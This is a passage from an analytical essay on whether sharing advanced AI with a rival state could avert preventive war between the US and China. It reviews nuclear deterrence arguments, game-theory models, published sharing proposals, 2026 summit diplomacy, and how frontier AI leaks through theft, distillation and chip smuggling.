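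None of these targets had nuclear weapons, however, and the attackers were much stronger militarily. In a Chinese attack on American AI, the state that was falling behind would be attacking a stronger nuclear power. Governments have also held back against weaker targets. Hendrycks and colleagues cite American plans for crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, neither of which was carried out.

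Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack on the state that has them. In 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked its airfields. But the two countries were already at war, so the attack is better evidence of what might happen to data centres during a war over Taiwan than of whether AI would cause a war.

The record is a poor guide to AI in other ways. A nuclear programme that depends on one reactor or a few enrichment halls is much easier to locate than the methods and staff behind an AI model. What a bomb can do is also fairly well understood, whereas governments disagree about what advanced AI will be able to do. And there are few cases, all of them attacks that the attacker thought could succeed.

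### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

Fearon's theory of preventive war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* requires a shift in power, and he has questioned whether AI would produce such a shift. In an essay in Kreps and colleagues' collection, he argues that AGI, including superintelligence, is unlikely to let any state escape nuclear retaliation.

Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A state with a secure nuclear force can threaten cities without winning on the battlefield. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of the United States'. Without a strong ally, it would once have been nearly helpless against a determined great power. Its nuclear weapons now make an invasion very dangerous. He compares older wars between great powers to wrestling, where size and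 strength matter most, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, where states bid with their willingness to risk nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

To overcome the rival's nuclear deterrent, the state leading in AI would need either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against those that survived. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time, and thousands of steps would have to go right. The attacker could never test the whole operation, and Fearon doubts that AI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

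The rival could also make the task harder by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or choosing its actions by coin toss, which no amount of intelligence can predict without information the attacker lacks. If missile defence became excellent, the rival could try to smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's country or hide them on the seabed. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

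If Fearon is right, the rival has less to fear from the leader's AI, and the leader could still destroy much of the rival's country if the rival attacked first. Both points weaken the case for sharing. The remaining advantages from AI would be mostly economic, or would affect disputes over territory neither side considers vital.

Fearon's argument depends most on the rival having time to notice the danger and build decoys, submarines or hidden launchers before the leader's new weapons are ready. He expects the leader to face delays too, since it has to turn an AI system's designs into factories, equipment and trained units. But he accepts that AI could for a while make a first strike against today's forces more promising, and that a one-sided ability to break into military networks could greatly help conventional operations in the short run. A rival that could not adjust quickly might still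 be tempted to act during such a period.

He thinks a planned first strike during that period is unlikely. He sees a greater risk in a severe crisis, when each side might strike because it feared the other was about to. Better-protected nuclear forces would do more than shared AI to calm such a crisis, and they would not require the leading state to hand anything over.

### Why mistaken beliefs may still lead to an attack

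An attack would depend on what the rival's leaders thought AI could do, whereas Fearon's essay concerns what it could actually do. Mueller stresses that beliefs about when AGI will arrive matter more for deterrence than the actual rate of progress. Leaders could start a disastrous war to prevent a technical breakthrough that was never going to happen. He cites Japan in 1941 as a state that attacked out of strategic desperation, and says China's leaders might feel similar desperation if they faced a decisive defeat in the AI race.

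Uncertainty about AI could make a government more or less likely to attack. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, sees the long and ambiguous period before AGI as the main danger, because states may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect uncertainty to restrain states, since a state that cannot tell how large its lead is or how long it will last has less reason to do anything dramatic with it. They also expect the United States and China to reach major milestones at about the same time, and cite models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that the gap is closing despite export controls.

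These views are easier to reconcile if the rival is uncertain about two things. If it does not know whether the leader's next system will be decisive, it has a reason to wait. If it thinks the system will probably be decisive but does not know when it will be finished, waiting is dangerous because it might miss the last safe moment to attack. In the second case, better information would make an attack less likely only if it showed that the deadline was far off or the danger exaggerated. A rival that learned it had three months left might attack sooner.

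There is little direct evidence about what China's leaders think. Katzke and Futerman cite Western studies of Chinese strategic writing, which describe "asymmetric strategic stability", the idea that relations between two nuclear powers can be stable even if one has a larger arsenal, as long as each remains vulnerable to the other. If Chinese officials think in these terms, an AI system that threatened their ability to retaliate would alarm them much more than one that made the American economy grow faster. China says it would never use nuclear weapons first, although its recent nuclear build-up has led some observers to doubt that.

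Mueller suggests that China might prefer to be a "fast follower", letting American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then stealing or copying the results and trying to make better use of them. Beijing might also doubt that Washington could effectively control an AGI built by a private laboratory. An attack would then make little sense, because it would destroy the research that China hoped to copy. Sharing would make little difference to the risk of war, since China already expected to catch up.

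If beliefs matter this much, one way to reduce the risk is to avoid frightening people. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell what AGI would do for its military power. He notes that the American government has little control over such claims, because AI companies and their supporters have strong reasons to make large ones that attract investment. The AI newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for policy researchers, who need to tell officials how powerful AI might become but may make a preventive attack more likely by convincing them.

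An offer to share could also alarm the rival. If the leader said it was handing over its best system to prevent a war, it would reveal that it thought the system was worth fighting over. A rival that had been relaxed about AI might then start to worry about whatever the leader had kept back. Sharing is therefore easier to justify when the rival is already alarmed.

### What games and exercises can add

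Researchers have also used game theory to study why two states might end up in a race that frightens one of them. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* considers whether the United States and China would each develop AGI as fast as possible because slowing down might give the other a decisive edge. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. According to RAND's summary, this could happen with AGI, but the two governments might instead decide that the risks of moving fast outweigh the benefit of arriving first, which would make cooperation possible.

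Katzke and Futerman think the second situation is the realistic one and model it as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their example, two states that both hold back get 10 each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better whatever the other state did. The disagreement is therefore over how much a state would gain by racing alone, after allowing for the risks of war and loss of control, and neither game can measure that gain.

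*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyzes a series of such games, then adds cumulative risks from misuse, from AI systems that do not do what their makers intend, and from the spread of the technology. It finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation in support of non-proliferation, which is nearly the opposite of diffusion. Two states that fear the same dangers may agree to keep advanced AI away from everyone else, and perhaps to limit their own work, without either giving the other anything.

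Exercises with human players bear more directly on how officials would behave. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of exercises called "Day After AGI", which used a scenario named Two Moonshots. Participants recommended how the American government should respond once an AGI had been developed. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was available, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to mean. Those who thought the first state to get it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to skip its usual procedures.

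Participants in the exercises who were given the same scenario disagreed about what to do because they disagreed about what the technology was, which supports Mueller's emphasis on beliefs. The exercises also suggest that a belief in first-mover advantage could remove some of the checks that normally slow a government down. But a more aggressive response need not mean an attack, and because the participants were advising Washington, the exercises are weaker evidence about what Beijing would do.

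Katzke and Futerman cite a war game by Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which players who had fallen behind in a race to radically transformative AI regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is limited evidence that a rival would attack, because the scenario assumed the answer to the hardest question, whether the technology would be transformative. The players also risked nothing by fighting, and officials who might lose their cities would probably be more careful.

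### The danger of a war to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash use a single framework to analyze the two possible wars over AGI, one to stop a monopoly and one to keep it. They identify variables that affect the pressure for preventive war, apply them to AGI, and work through three scenarios in which that pressure might lead to fighting. They treat the question as political and ask what would follow if technical forecasts that AGI will transform the balance of power were right.

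Even on that assumption, they judge the probability of war low in absolute terms. They find war more likely to be started to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A second version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, which could include strikes that never grow into a war. These are judgements from a framework, without measured probabilities.

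The illustration of the two states dividing a pie each year suggests one reason the order might be right. In it, a rival with a 0.4 chance of winning a war attacks if it expects that chance to fall by more than 0.078. If the leader has a monopoly on AGI and a 0.9 chance of winning, and the other numbers stay the same, it attacks if it expects its chance to fall by more than about 0.022. The leader's threshold is lower because concessions mean less to a state that would almost certainly win. The most the other side can offer this year is the whole pie, which is a large improvement on a 0.4 chance of getting it but only a small improvement on a 0.9 chance.

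The leader would also accept a more costly war than the rival would. Fighting now would be worth 9 to it, minus the cost of the war, while a peace that gave it this year's whole pie and nothing afterwards would be worth 1. If it expected its chance of winning to drop from 0.9 to 0.6 as the rival caught up, it would therefore attack unless the war cost it more than eight years' worth of the pie. (The threshold formula gives 26, but it fails here, as it did for nuclear deterrence, because it lets the leader's later share of the pie fall below zero.) The rival in the earlier illustration would not attack if the cost exceeded three years' worth. A state with AGI would also have practical reasons to be more willing to fight, since it would know much more about what it was fighting over and might think its new weapons had made the war less costly.

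Fearon's doubts about AI and nuclear weapons also apply here. A monopoly on AGI would not make it safe to bomb a nuclear-armed rival if the rival could still retaliate, and getting everything in dispute for eight years may not be worth a nuclear war. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it.

Still, the finding weakens the case for sharing. Sharing is supposed to prevent an attack by the rival, but it may increase the risk of an attack by the leader, which Burdette and Demelash consider more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack by the rival is 1% and the chance of an attack by the leader is 2%. If sharing lowered the first to 0.5% and raised the second to 2.5%, the total risk would not change, and the leader would have given up its advantage for no gain in safety.

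The timing of the sharing probably matters a great deal. If the leader shares its systems as it develops them, it never has a monopoly to defend, so both motives for war would shrink. But a large theft after the leader has gained a monopoly would create roughly the situation that Burdette and Demelash consider more dangerous.

An offer made after the leader has a monopoly falls somewhere between these cases, because the rival would have to judge how long the leader was likely to keep consenting.

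If sharing gave both the United States and China AGI, they might want to stop a third country from getting it. Fearon thinks they could have a common interest in keeping AI-designed biological and chemical weapons from spreading, much as the United States and the Soviet Union came to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. A third state close to building its own system could then face pressure, or an attack, from both.

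## Proposals to offer advanced AI to a rival

A leader who wanted to share advanced AI would have to decide what to hand over, when, and what to ask for in return. Most published proposals would give the rival economic benefits, safety information or supervised use of someone else's system. A few would give it technology or control that could change the military balance. Stafford and Trager's proposal is the one with a formal model. It is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they are not building bombs.

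### Trading technology for restraint

Stafford and Trager model two states that build up "basic" AI knowledge one discovery at a time, with the leader starting some number of discoveries ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which costs 1. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states no matter which one caused it. The race ends when a state reaches a breakthrough called transformative AI, which happens at a level of knowledge that nobody knows in advance. In every later period, the winner receives a benefit and the loser suffers a loss.

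Each discovery also has a fixed value per period. If only one state has the discovery, it keeps the whole value, and if both have it, they split the value equally. At the end of each period, the leader can pass some of its discoveries to the rival.

Stafford and Trager examine a deal in which the rival does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between the two states never changes. The leader keeps the final discovery that produces transformative AI. If the leader withholds a transfer, or the rival starts researching, both states race from then on.

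Sharing a discovery creates no value of its own in this model, because whatever the rival gains, the leader loses. The joint gain comes from the rival giving up its own research, which saves the cost of repeating the leader's work and avoids the failures that research could cause. The model assumes that the leader has already tested whatever it shares, so the rival can use it safely.

Both sides prefer the deal to a race only when the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a state that does research makes a discovery 40% of the time, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The payoff is 1 per period for winning and −4 for losing. A rival that is one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If it is two behind, both sides prefer the deal. If it is three or more behind, the leader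 refuses, since it will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

A less important breakthrough can make the deal impossible. If the harm from losing is 1 instead of 4, the rival would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader no longer minds a race enough to offer the deal.

Whether a deal works also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If they are worth little, a rival that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. If they are worth a great deal, each side gains too much by breaking the deal, so no deal holds at any gap. In between, much depends on how dangerous the rival's research would be. A leader that expects it to cause damaging accidents will keep sharing however far ahead it is.

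The deal can also work despite some secrecy. In one extension, the rival can do research in secret, but for some parameter values it chooses not to, mainly when the breakthrough is far off or failures are common or severe. In another, the rival cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares them on a fixed schedule. This can work too, but a leader that has made no discoveries for a while may have nothing left to share, and the rival cannot tell this from cheating.

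Stafford and Trager also test paying the rival money to stop its research. This sometimes works, but in other cases it fails because the gap grows while the rival's research is paused. Eventually the leader has no reason to keep paying, so a rival that expects this never stops. Shared technology keeps the rival close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to go on sharing.

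The main weakness of Stafford and Trager's model as a guide to preventing war is that neither state can attack the other. They leave conflict and sabotage to later work. The deal also guarantees that the leader reaches the breakthrough first, the outcome a frightened rival might go to war to prevent.

Adding an attack to the numerical example shows how much the size of the rival's loss matters. With only the leader doing research, the breakthrough takes 25 periods on average. In today's terms, the rival's loss from that breakthrough would be about 35 times what a state spends on research in a period, and the technology it would receive is worth about the same to it. An attack that ended the leader's programme would prevent the loss but also end the transfers, so the rival would gain very little even if attacking cost it nothing. If losing were five times as bad, which is closer to the fear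 of being trampled, the loss would be about 173 times a state's research spending per period, while the transfers would still be worth 35 times. The rival would then have a strong reason to attack despite the deal.

This proposal relies on the rival believing that the transfers are real, which is one of the four premises in the argument for sharing. It also relies on a modified version of another premise, that the leader loses less by sharing than by racing, whereas the original compares sharing with war. It does not assume that the rival would attack, and it does not make the power shift smaller.

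### Offering a deal from a position of strength

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies first get well ahead in AI. Once it was clear that they would win, they would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a guarantee not to interfere in their affairs. In return, those states would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. He expects them to agree because they would have no better option, and he wants the offer to head off a desperate attempt at sabotage.

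Aschenbrenner thus accepts that a rival might attack out of fear. But he would try to make the power shift tolerable to the rival without making it smaller, so his proposal depends heavily on whether the rival believes the guarantee. An offer that waits until the winner is clear might also come after the most dangerous period, because a rival has most reason to attack before the lead becomes decisive. To avoid this, the rival would have to learn of the offer early and believe it. The leader may also lack a motive to make the offer. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that is far ahead often has no reason to make a deal unless it fears sabotage.

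In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not agree to slow AI development under a deal that leaves it permanently second. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. The most obvious form of throttling is to restrict China's supply of chips. The United States could then relax those restrictions in exchange for slower development on both sides.

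China's public statements fit the first part of this argument. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace while urging the United States and its partners to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". China's foreign ministry answered that "narratives of threat" disrupt AI governance, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, said that Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to assert American dominance. These statements are weaker evidence of what China would accept in private, since a government that meant to bargain might say the same things in public.

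If the United States and China slowed AI development equally, China would stay second. For China to close some of the gap, the United States would have to slow down more, sell China more chips or share technology. Threatening to squeeze China's chip supply could also backfire, because carrying out the threat would make the expected power shift larger and give China more reason to attack if the talks failed.

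*Sharing the AI Windfall* comes closest to arguing that sharing AI could avert war. It warns that China might attack American data centres to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage. To get China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, the United States might therefore have to share power as well as benefits, perhaps by giving China unmonitored access to the best American models or a say in how the United States uses them. Such an offer relies on all four premises.

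The essay spends more time on smaller offers that would leave the American lead intact. The United States could, for instance, give a competitor specialised models that are mainly useful for defence. In exchange, the competitor would stop certain dangerous projects and promise not to steal model weights. Washington could also limit what it gave away in several ways:

- offering general models one to three generations behind its best
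- limiting how fast a model runs or how many copies can run at once
- keeping the model on American machines and monitoring its use
- supplying computing power that can run existing models but not train new ones

A slow, monitored model from three generations ago might not reassure a rival that feared for its survival, though the same limits would make the offer easier for Congress or the armed forces to accept. The essay suggests starting with small, reversible steps. China might pause part of its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement.

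Other proposals make benefits conditional on membership. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises, is modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together deny essential inputs to states that stayed out. A rival could join on these terms, but if it refused it would fall further behind, which could increase the fear of war.

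*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a joint project of the United States and its allies, with private companies taking part and chip restrictions keeping China away from the cutting edge. The paper accepts that adversaries could see this as a threat to their security, sovereignty and regime stability, and it suggests offering them information and perhaps inspections, as in nuclear arms control. Inspections could calm a rival that had overestimated the project, but they could also confirm its fears if they showed that the project was about to succeed.

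### Open publication and joint control

A leader could instead make its technology available to everyone. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separately analyses openness about source code, science, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals. He expects more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, because more people can use what developers have already made.

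The long-term effects are harder to judge. Openness makes it less likely that one group will control advanced AI, which is what advocates of sharing want. But open code and science could leave several developers almost level just before advanced AI arrives. A developer might then lose the race by using a safety measure that took time or made its system perform worse. Bostrom thinks openness about safety methods and goals is more plausibly good in both the short and the long term.

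His analysis covers the overall effects of openness and does not propose a way to prevent war. For open publication to work as reassurance, it must make the power shift smaller, and the leader must lose less by it than it would in a war. The rival has less reason to doubt a published model than a private gift, since anyone can test the published model, but it may still wonder what the leader has kept back. The leader gets no promise in return, and terrorists and hostile third states receive the same technology as the rival.

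China has called for wider access to AI for some years. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it said that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI and opposed exclusive blocs that hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries.

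These appeals are about fairness and development, and they do not depend on any of the four premises. They also serve China's interests. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing was courting the rest of the world with open-source AI in September 2026. The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Chinese experts see open models as less powerful but valuable for winning influence over the world's AI systems. China would gain if the United States opened its best models too, but it has not offered to stop its own development in return.

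Some people would put advanced AI under joint control. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), with contributors from several countries including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, argues for building such systems multinationally. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy goes further. It starts from Hendrycks and colleagues' idea that rivals will sabotage any bid for dominance, and adds an international organisation to control computing resources. At first, that organisation would make decisions much as the European Coal and Steel Community did.

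Joint control over chips could directly address the fear of war, because neither state could train a decisive system without the other knowing. This assumes that the rival fears a shift in power large enough to make attacking worthwhile, and that joint control would make that shift smaller. The leading state would have to give up sole control of its own machines, though it would not have to give the rival a copy of anything. West Germany accepted joint control of its coal and steel six years after a total defeat, whereas the United States would be making the same concession while it was ahead.

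### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The two governments have not gone nearly that far. CBS News reported that after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China said they had agreed to hold talks on AI, though the White House did not confirm it at the time. Roytburg reported that the first talks took place in September. When Xi visited Washington that month, the two sides announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan 2026) reported that it would cover the "risks and benefits" of the technology. The word "benefits" could include some kind of sharing, but nothing since then suggests that either government meant it that way.

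At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

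Such a rule might make an accidental war less likely if both armed forces followed it. It would do little to reduce the fear that leads to preventive war, since a human commander could still order a first strike that uses a much better AI system.

None of these accounts mentions an offer of model weights, know-how or access to American models. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, and China objected.

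Chip sales come closest to a transfer of capability. China may buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, though Bessent, who called it the company's second-tier AI chip, said that China had ordered few. Trump has suggested that the United States could also sell China Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. This resembles Stafford and Trager's deal, in which the rival receives older technology and the leader keeps a constant lead, except that China does not have to stop any research in return.

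The American case for these sales has been commercial. In *Back to the Future*, Rhodium Group says an earlier decision to sell weaker chips was meant to keep China "hooked" on American AI technology, and doubts that this fits Beijing's push for self-sufficiency. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) made the same objection to selling the H200, and added that the sale contradicted the government's goal of staying ahead. Chips can help a rival catch up whatever the seller's motive, but these sales are little evidence of whether Washington would share AI to prevent a war, because it has not given that as a reason for them.

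### Proposals that hand over nothing

Several writers think the leader can reduce the risk of war without giving the rival any capability. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, gather better intelligence on other countries' AI and keep investing to avoid falling behind. His plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, centres on making the United States more resilient by dispersing and protecting its AI infrastructure and preparing the rest of society for attacks and accidents involving AI.

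Mazarr disputes the premise that a rival is likely to attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and many of its advantages to take years to have practical effects. If so, no single moment would let one state dominate the others. He also notes that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, with no approaching moment of severe disadvantage.

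If he is right about the pace of AI progress, sharing is probably unnecessary. In the example of two states dividing a pie, the leader could use ordinary concessions to compensate for a shift that came over four years. If progress is sudden, his plan is much weaker. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and preparations against terrorism or cyberattacks would not show the rival how the leader meant to use a decisive advantage.

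Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy also relies on resilience, along with ways to counter AI-enabled weapons. It draws on the Cold War, when protecting each side's ability to survive an attack helped to stabilise the nuclear rivalry. But the strategy would not reduce the rival's fear, and might increase it, depending on which capabilities the United States chose to develop. A better missile defence, for example, would protect Americans from Chinese weapons but also weaken China's ability to retaliate.

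A narrower approach leaves the balance of power alone and deals with dangers the two states share. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), an article republished by the University of Technology Sydney, that the United States could gain from cooperation on safety without having to trust China, give it frontier models or slow American AI work. Both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains.

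Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that the two countries could share good practice in cybersecurity, work together against terrorist misuse and hold low-level technical talks. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests "AI safety in parallel", which needs no agreement because each country could reduce the risks for its own reasons, whatever the other does.

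These ideas seem much easier to carry out than sharing frontier models, and the dialogue between the two governments already covers some of them. They could also ease the fear that a leader might lose control of its AI, which giving the rival a copy would not remove. But they do not remove the fear of domination, because a rival that was confident the leader's system was safe could still worry about what the leader would do with it.

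### How other countries might react

Most of these proposals concern two states, although a deal between the United States and China would affect many others. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that their model includes only the welfare of the two states in the race, and that for some technologies the rest of the world might be better off with a total ban or with faster competition.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the case used to illustrate the model, is more informative about third states than about a bargain between rivals. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries without it. Many of those countries, including allies of the superpowers, objected to a permanent division between nuclear powers and everyone else. Several were thought capable of building a bomb within about a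 decade, so the superpowers could not ignore them. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968, after the drafters had added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology.

If the two leading AI powers shared advanced systems only with each other, other countries would probably make the same complaint. India, Japan or the European states might ask for access, build their own systems or cooperate with one another. Some experts outside the two governments seem to be thinking about shared projects. Abecassis and colleagues' blueprint, whose contributors include people from the Paris Peace Forum and the Canadian AI institute Mila, discusses multinational development.

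Countries that fear China would object to giving it advanced AI. Taiwan and Japan depend partly on American military superiority, and a transfer that reassured Beijing could make it more willing to threaten them. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering protection and money to allies such as Taiwan that are important to the AI supply chain. The United States might need to do that alongside any transfer to China, which would make the policy more expensive. Some allies might reconsider their decision not to build nuclear weapons if they doubted American protection.

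Other countries already face limits meant to keep China behind. The chip rule of November 2026 requires licences for shipments of advanced American chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics. Governments that accepted these limits would have good reason to be angry if Washington then gave Beijing something better. But they might also gain from a deal if it removed the reason for the limits or made a war between their two largest trading partners less likely.

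Washington could reduce these objections by also offering something to third states, as the non-proliferation treaty did. But each additional state that received the weights would make it harder to keep a dangerous model from spreading, so third states would probably get some of the technology's benefits but not the weights.

### Which proposals would change the military balance

The table describes what a rival would receive if each proposal worked as its supporters intend.

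| Proposal | What the rival would receive | Effect on its military power |
|---|---|---|
| Stafford and Trager | Older discoveries, but not the breakthrough | Some, because much AI knowledge has military uses |
| Aschenbrenner | Peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference | Very little |
| *Sharing the AI Windfall*, benefits only | Money, older or specialised models, supervised access | Little, except for defensive tools |
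| *Sharing the AI Windfall*, power-sharing | Unmonitored use of the best models, or a say in their use | Large |
| Chips for Peace | Benefits, if it accepts the rules | Little |
| Allied project | Information and perhaps inspections | None directly |
| Salib and Goldstein | Mutual pacing, perhaps with easier access to chips | Depends on the chips |
| Openness in AI development | Whatever developers publish | Large, if they publish their best models |
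| Joint control of computing resources | A share in control | Large, because the leader loses sole control |
| Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller, safety cooperation | Promises or safety information | None directly |

Proposals to share only AI's economic benefits are the easiest for the leading state to accept, but they do little for a rival that fears losing its nuclear deterrent. Power-sharing, open release of the best models and joint control would all address that fear, but they would also give the rival more bargaining leverage. Power-sharing and open release could also put dangerous systems in more hands.

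Sharing only defensive technology is a possible compromise. AI that helped a rival protect its command networks from hackers would make a disarming first strike harder, and would be less useful for attacking the leader than a general model. It could still be used for attack, because a system that finds flaws in its owner's networks can usually find them in someone else's. Even so, sharing it might reduce the fear of war while giving up less than handing over a frontier model would.

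## Accepting that frontier AI will leak to a rival

Washington has not offered Beijing its best AI, but Chinese developers may be able to get much of it anyway. Spies can steal a model's weights, companies can train their own models on its answers, smugglers can bring in chips, and engineers can take what they know to new employers. Some writers think these routes are enough to stop any state from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If so, the rival has less reason to attack, and the leading state could help keep the peace by not trying too hard to stop the leaks.

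### Why leakage might keep the peace

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Mazarr, doubt that any single step in AI would let one state dominate the rest. Dominance might require a state to have AI at level 30 while its competitors were still at level 15, and they think theft is one reason such a gap would be hard to open. They cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which can stop top-priority operations by the best-resourced states. AI companies are probably at security level 2 or 3, and a few months of quick fixes would not get them to 4 or 5. So a competitor may always be able to catch up by stealing the leader's weights.

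They also draw on work by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner, who argue that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which would make pushing the frontier more expensive than following it. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived, and name the policy researcher Helen Toner among those who hold it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this point to argue that racing for dominance is futile, and they do not recommend leaving laboratories unprotected. A case for tolerating leaks would also have to assume that the rival's leaders expect to catch up and hold back from attacking for that reason.

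The illustration of the divided pie gives a rough idea of how sure they would have to be. In it, the leader's advance would cut the rival's chance of winning a war from 0.4 to 0.1, and the rival attacked because fighting now was worth 3 to it and peace only 1. Suppose the rival thinks it has a chance q of copying the advance in time, which would keep its chance of winning at 0.4. Peace is then worth 1 + 2.7q, so the rival would have to be about 74% sure of copying the advance in time for peace to be worth as much as fighting. If the leader could concede only half of this year's pie, the rival would have to be 93% sure.

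### What each kind of leak transfers

Weight theft is the only kind of leak that gives the rival the whole model at once. The rival gets the leader's ability as of the day of the theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the rival must be skilled enough to use and improve the model. They expect future AI systems to supply some of that skill, for instance by helping to host a stolen model.

Copying a model from its outputs transfers less. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho for a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes how developers used answers from DeepSeek's R1 model to train smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen family. The largest copy was nearly the size of R1 and scored 62% on a test of hard science questions, against R1's 72%. A copy about a twenty-fifth of R1's size scored 34%. On a mathematics test, the smallest copy scored 84% against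 R1's 97%, so narrow skills seem to transfer better than broad knowledge.

Ho guesses, with low confidence, that copying another model's outputs lets a developer reach a given level of capability with several times less computing power. That would not close the gap between the companies, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. To get strong reasoning, a developer that copies outputs also still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

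Ideas can spread without theft. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little had been published about how it worked. Several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with their own within months, and some used several times less computing power. Knowing that something works persuades others to work on it, and the leader can prevent that only by hiding its success.

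Employees carry methods from one company to another, and some may leak them on purpose, as a few atomic scientists did in the 1940s. But staff also move to the leading country. Ho reports that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and that early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek after adjusting for prices.

Smuggled chips transfer no knowledge, but they may matter most to a rival that already has good engineers. Chinese companies can also rent chips through cloud services or buy some legally. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a state's power to depend on both the quality of its AI and how many chips it has to run that AI. By that reasoning, a rival with the leader's best model but a tenth of the leader's chips would have an AI workforce about a tenth the size of the leader's.

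### Accusations of copying

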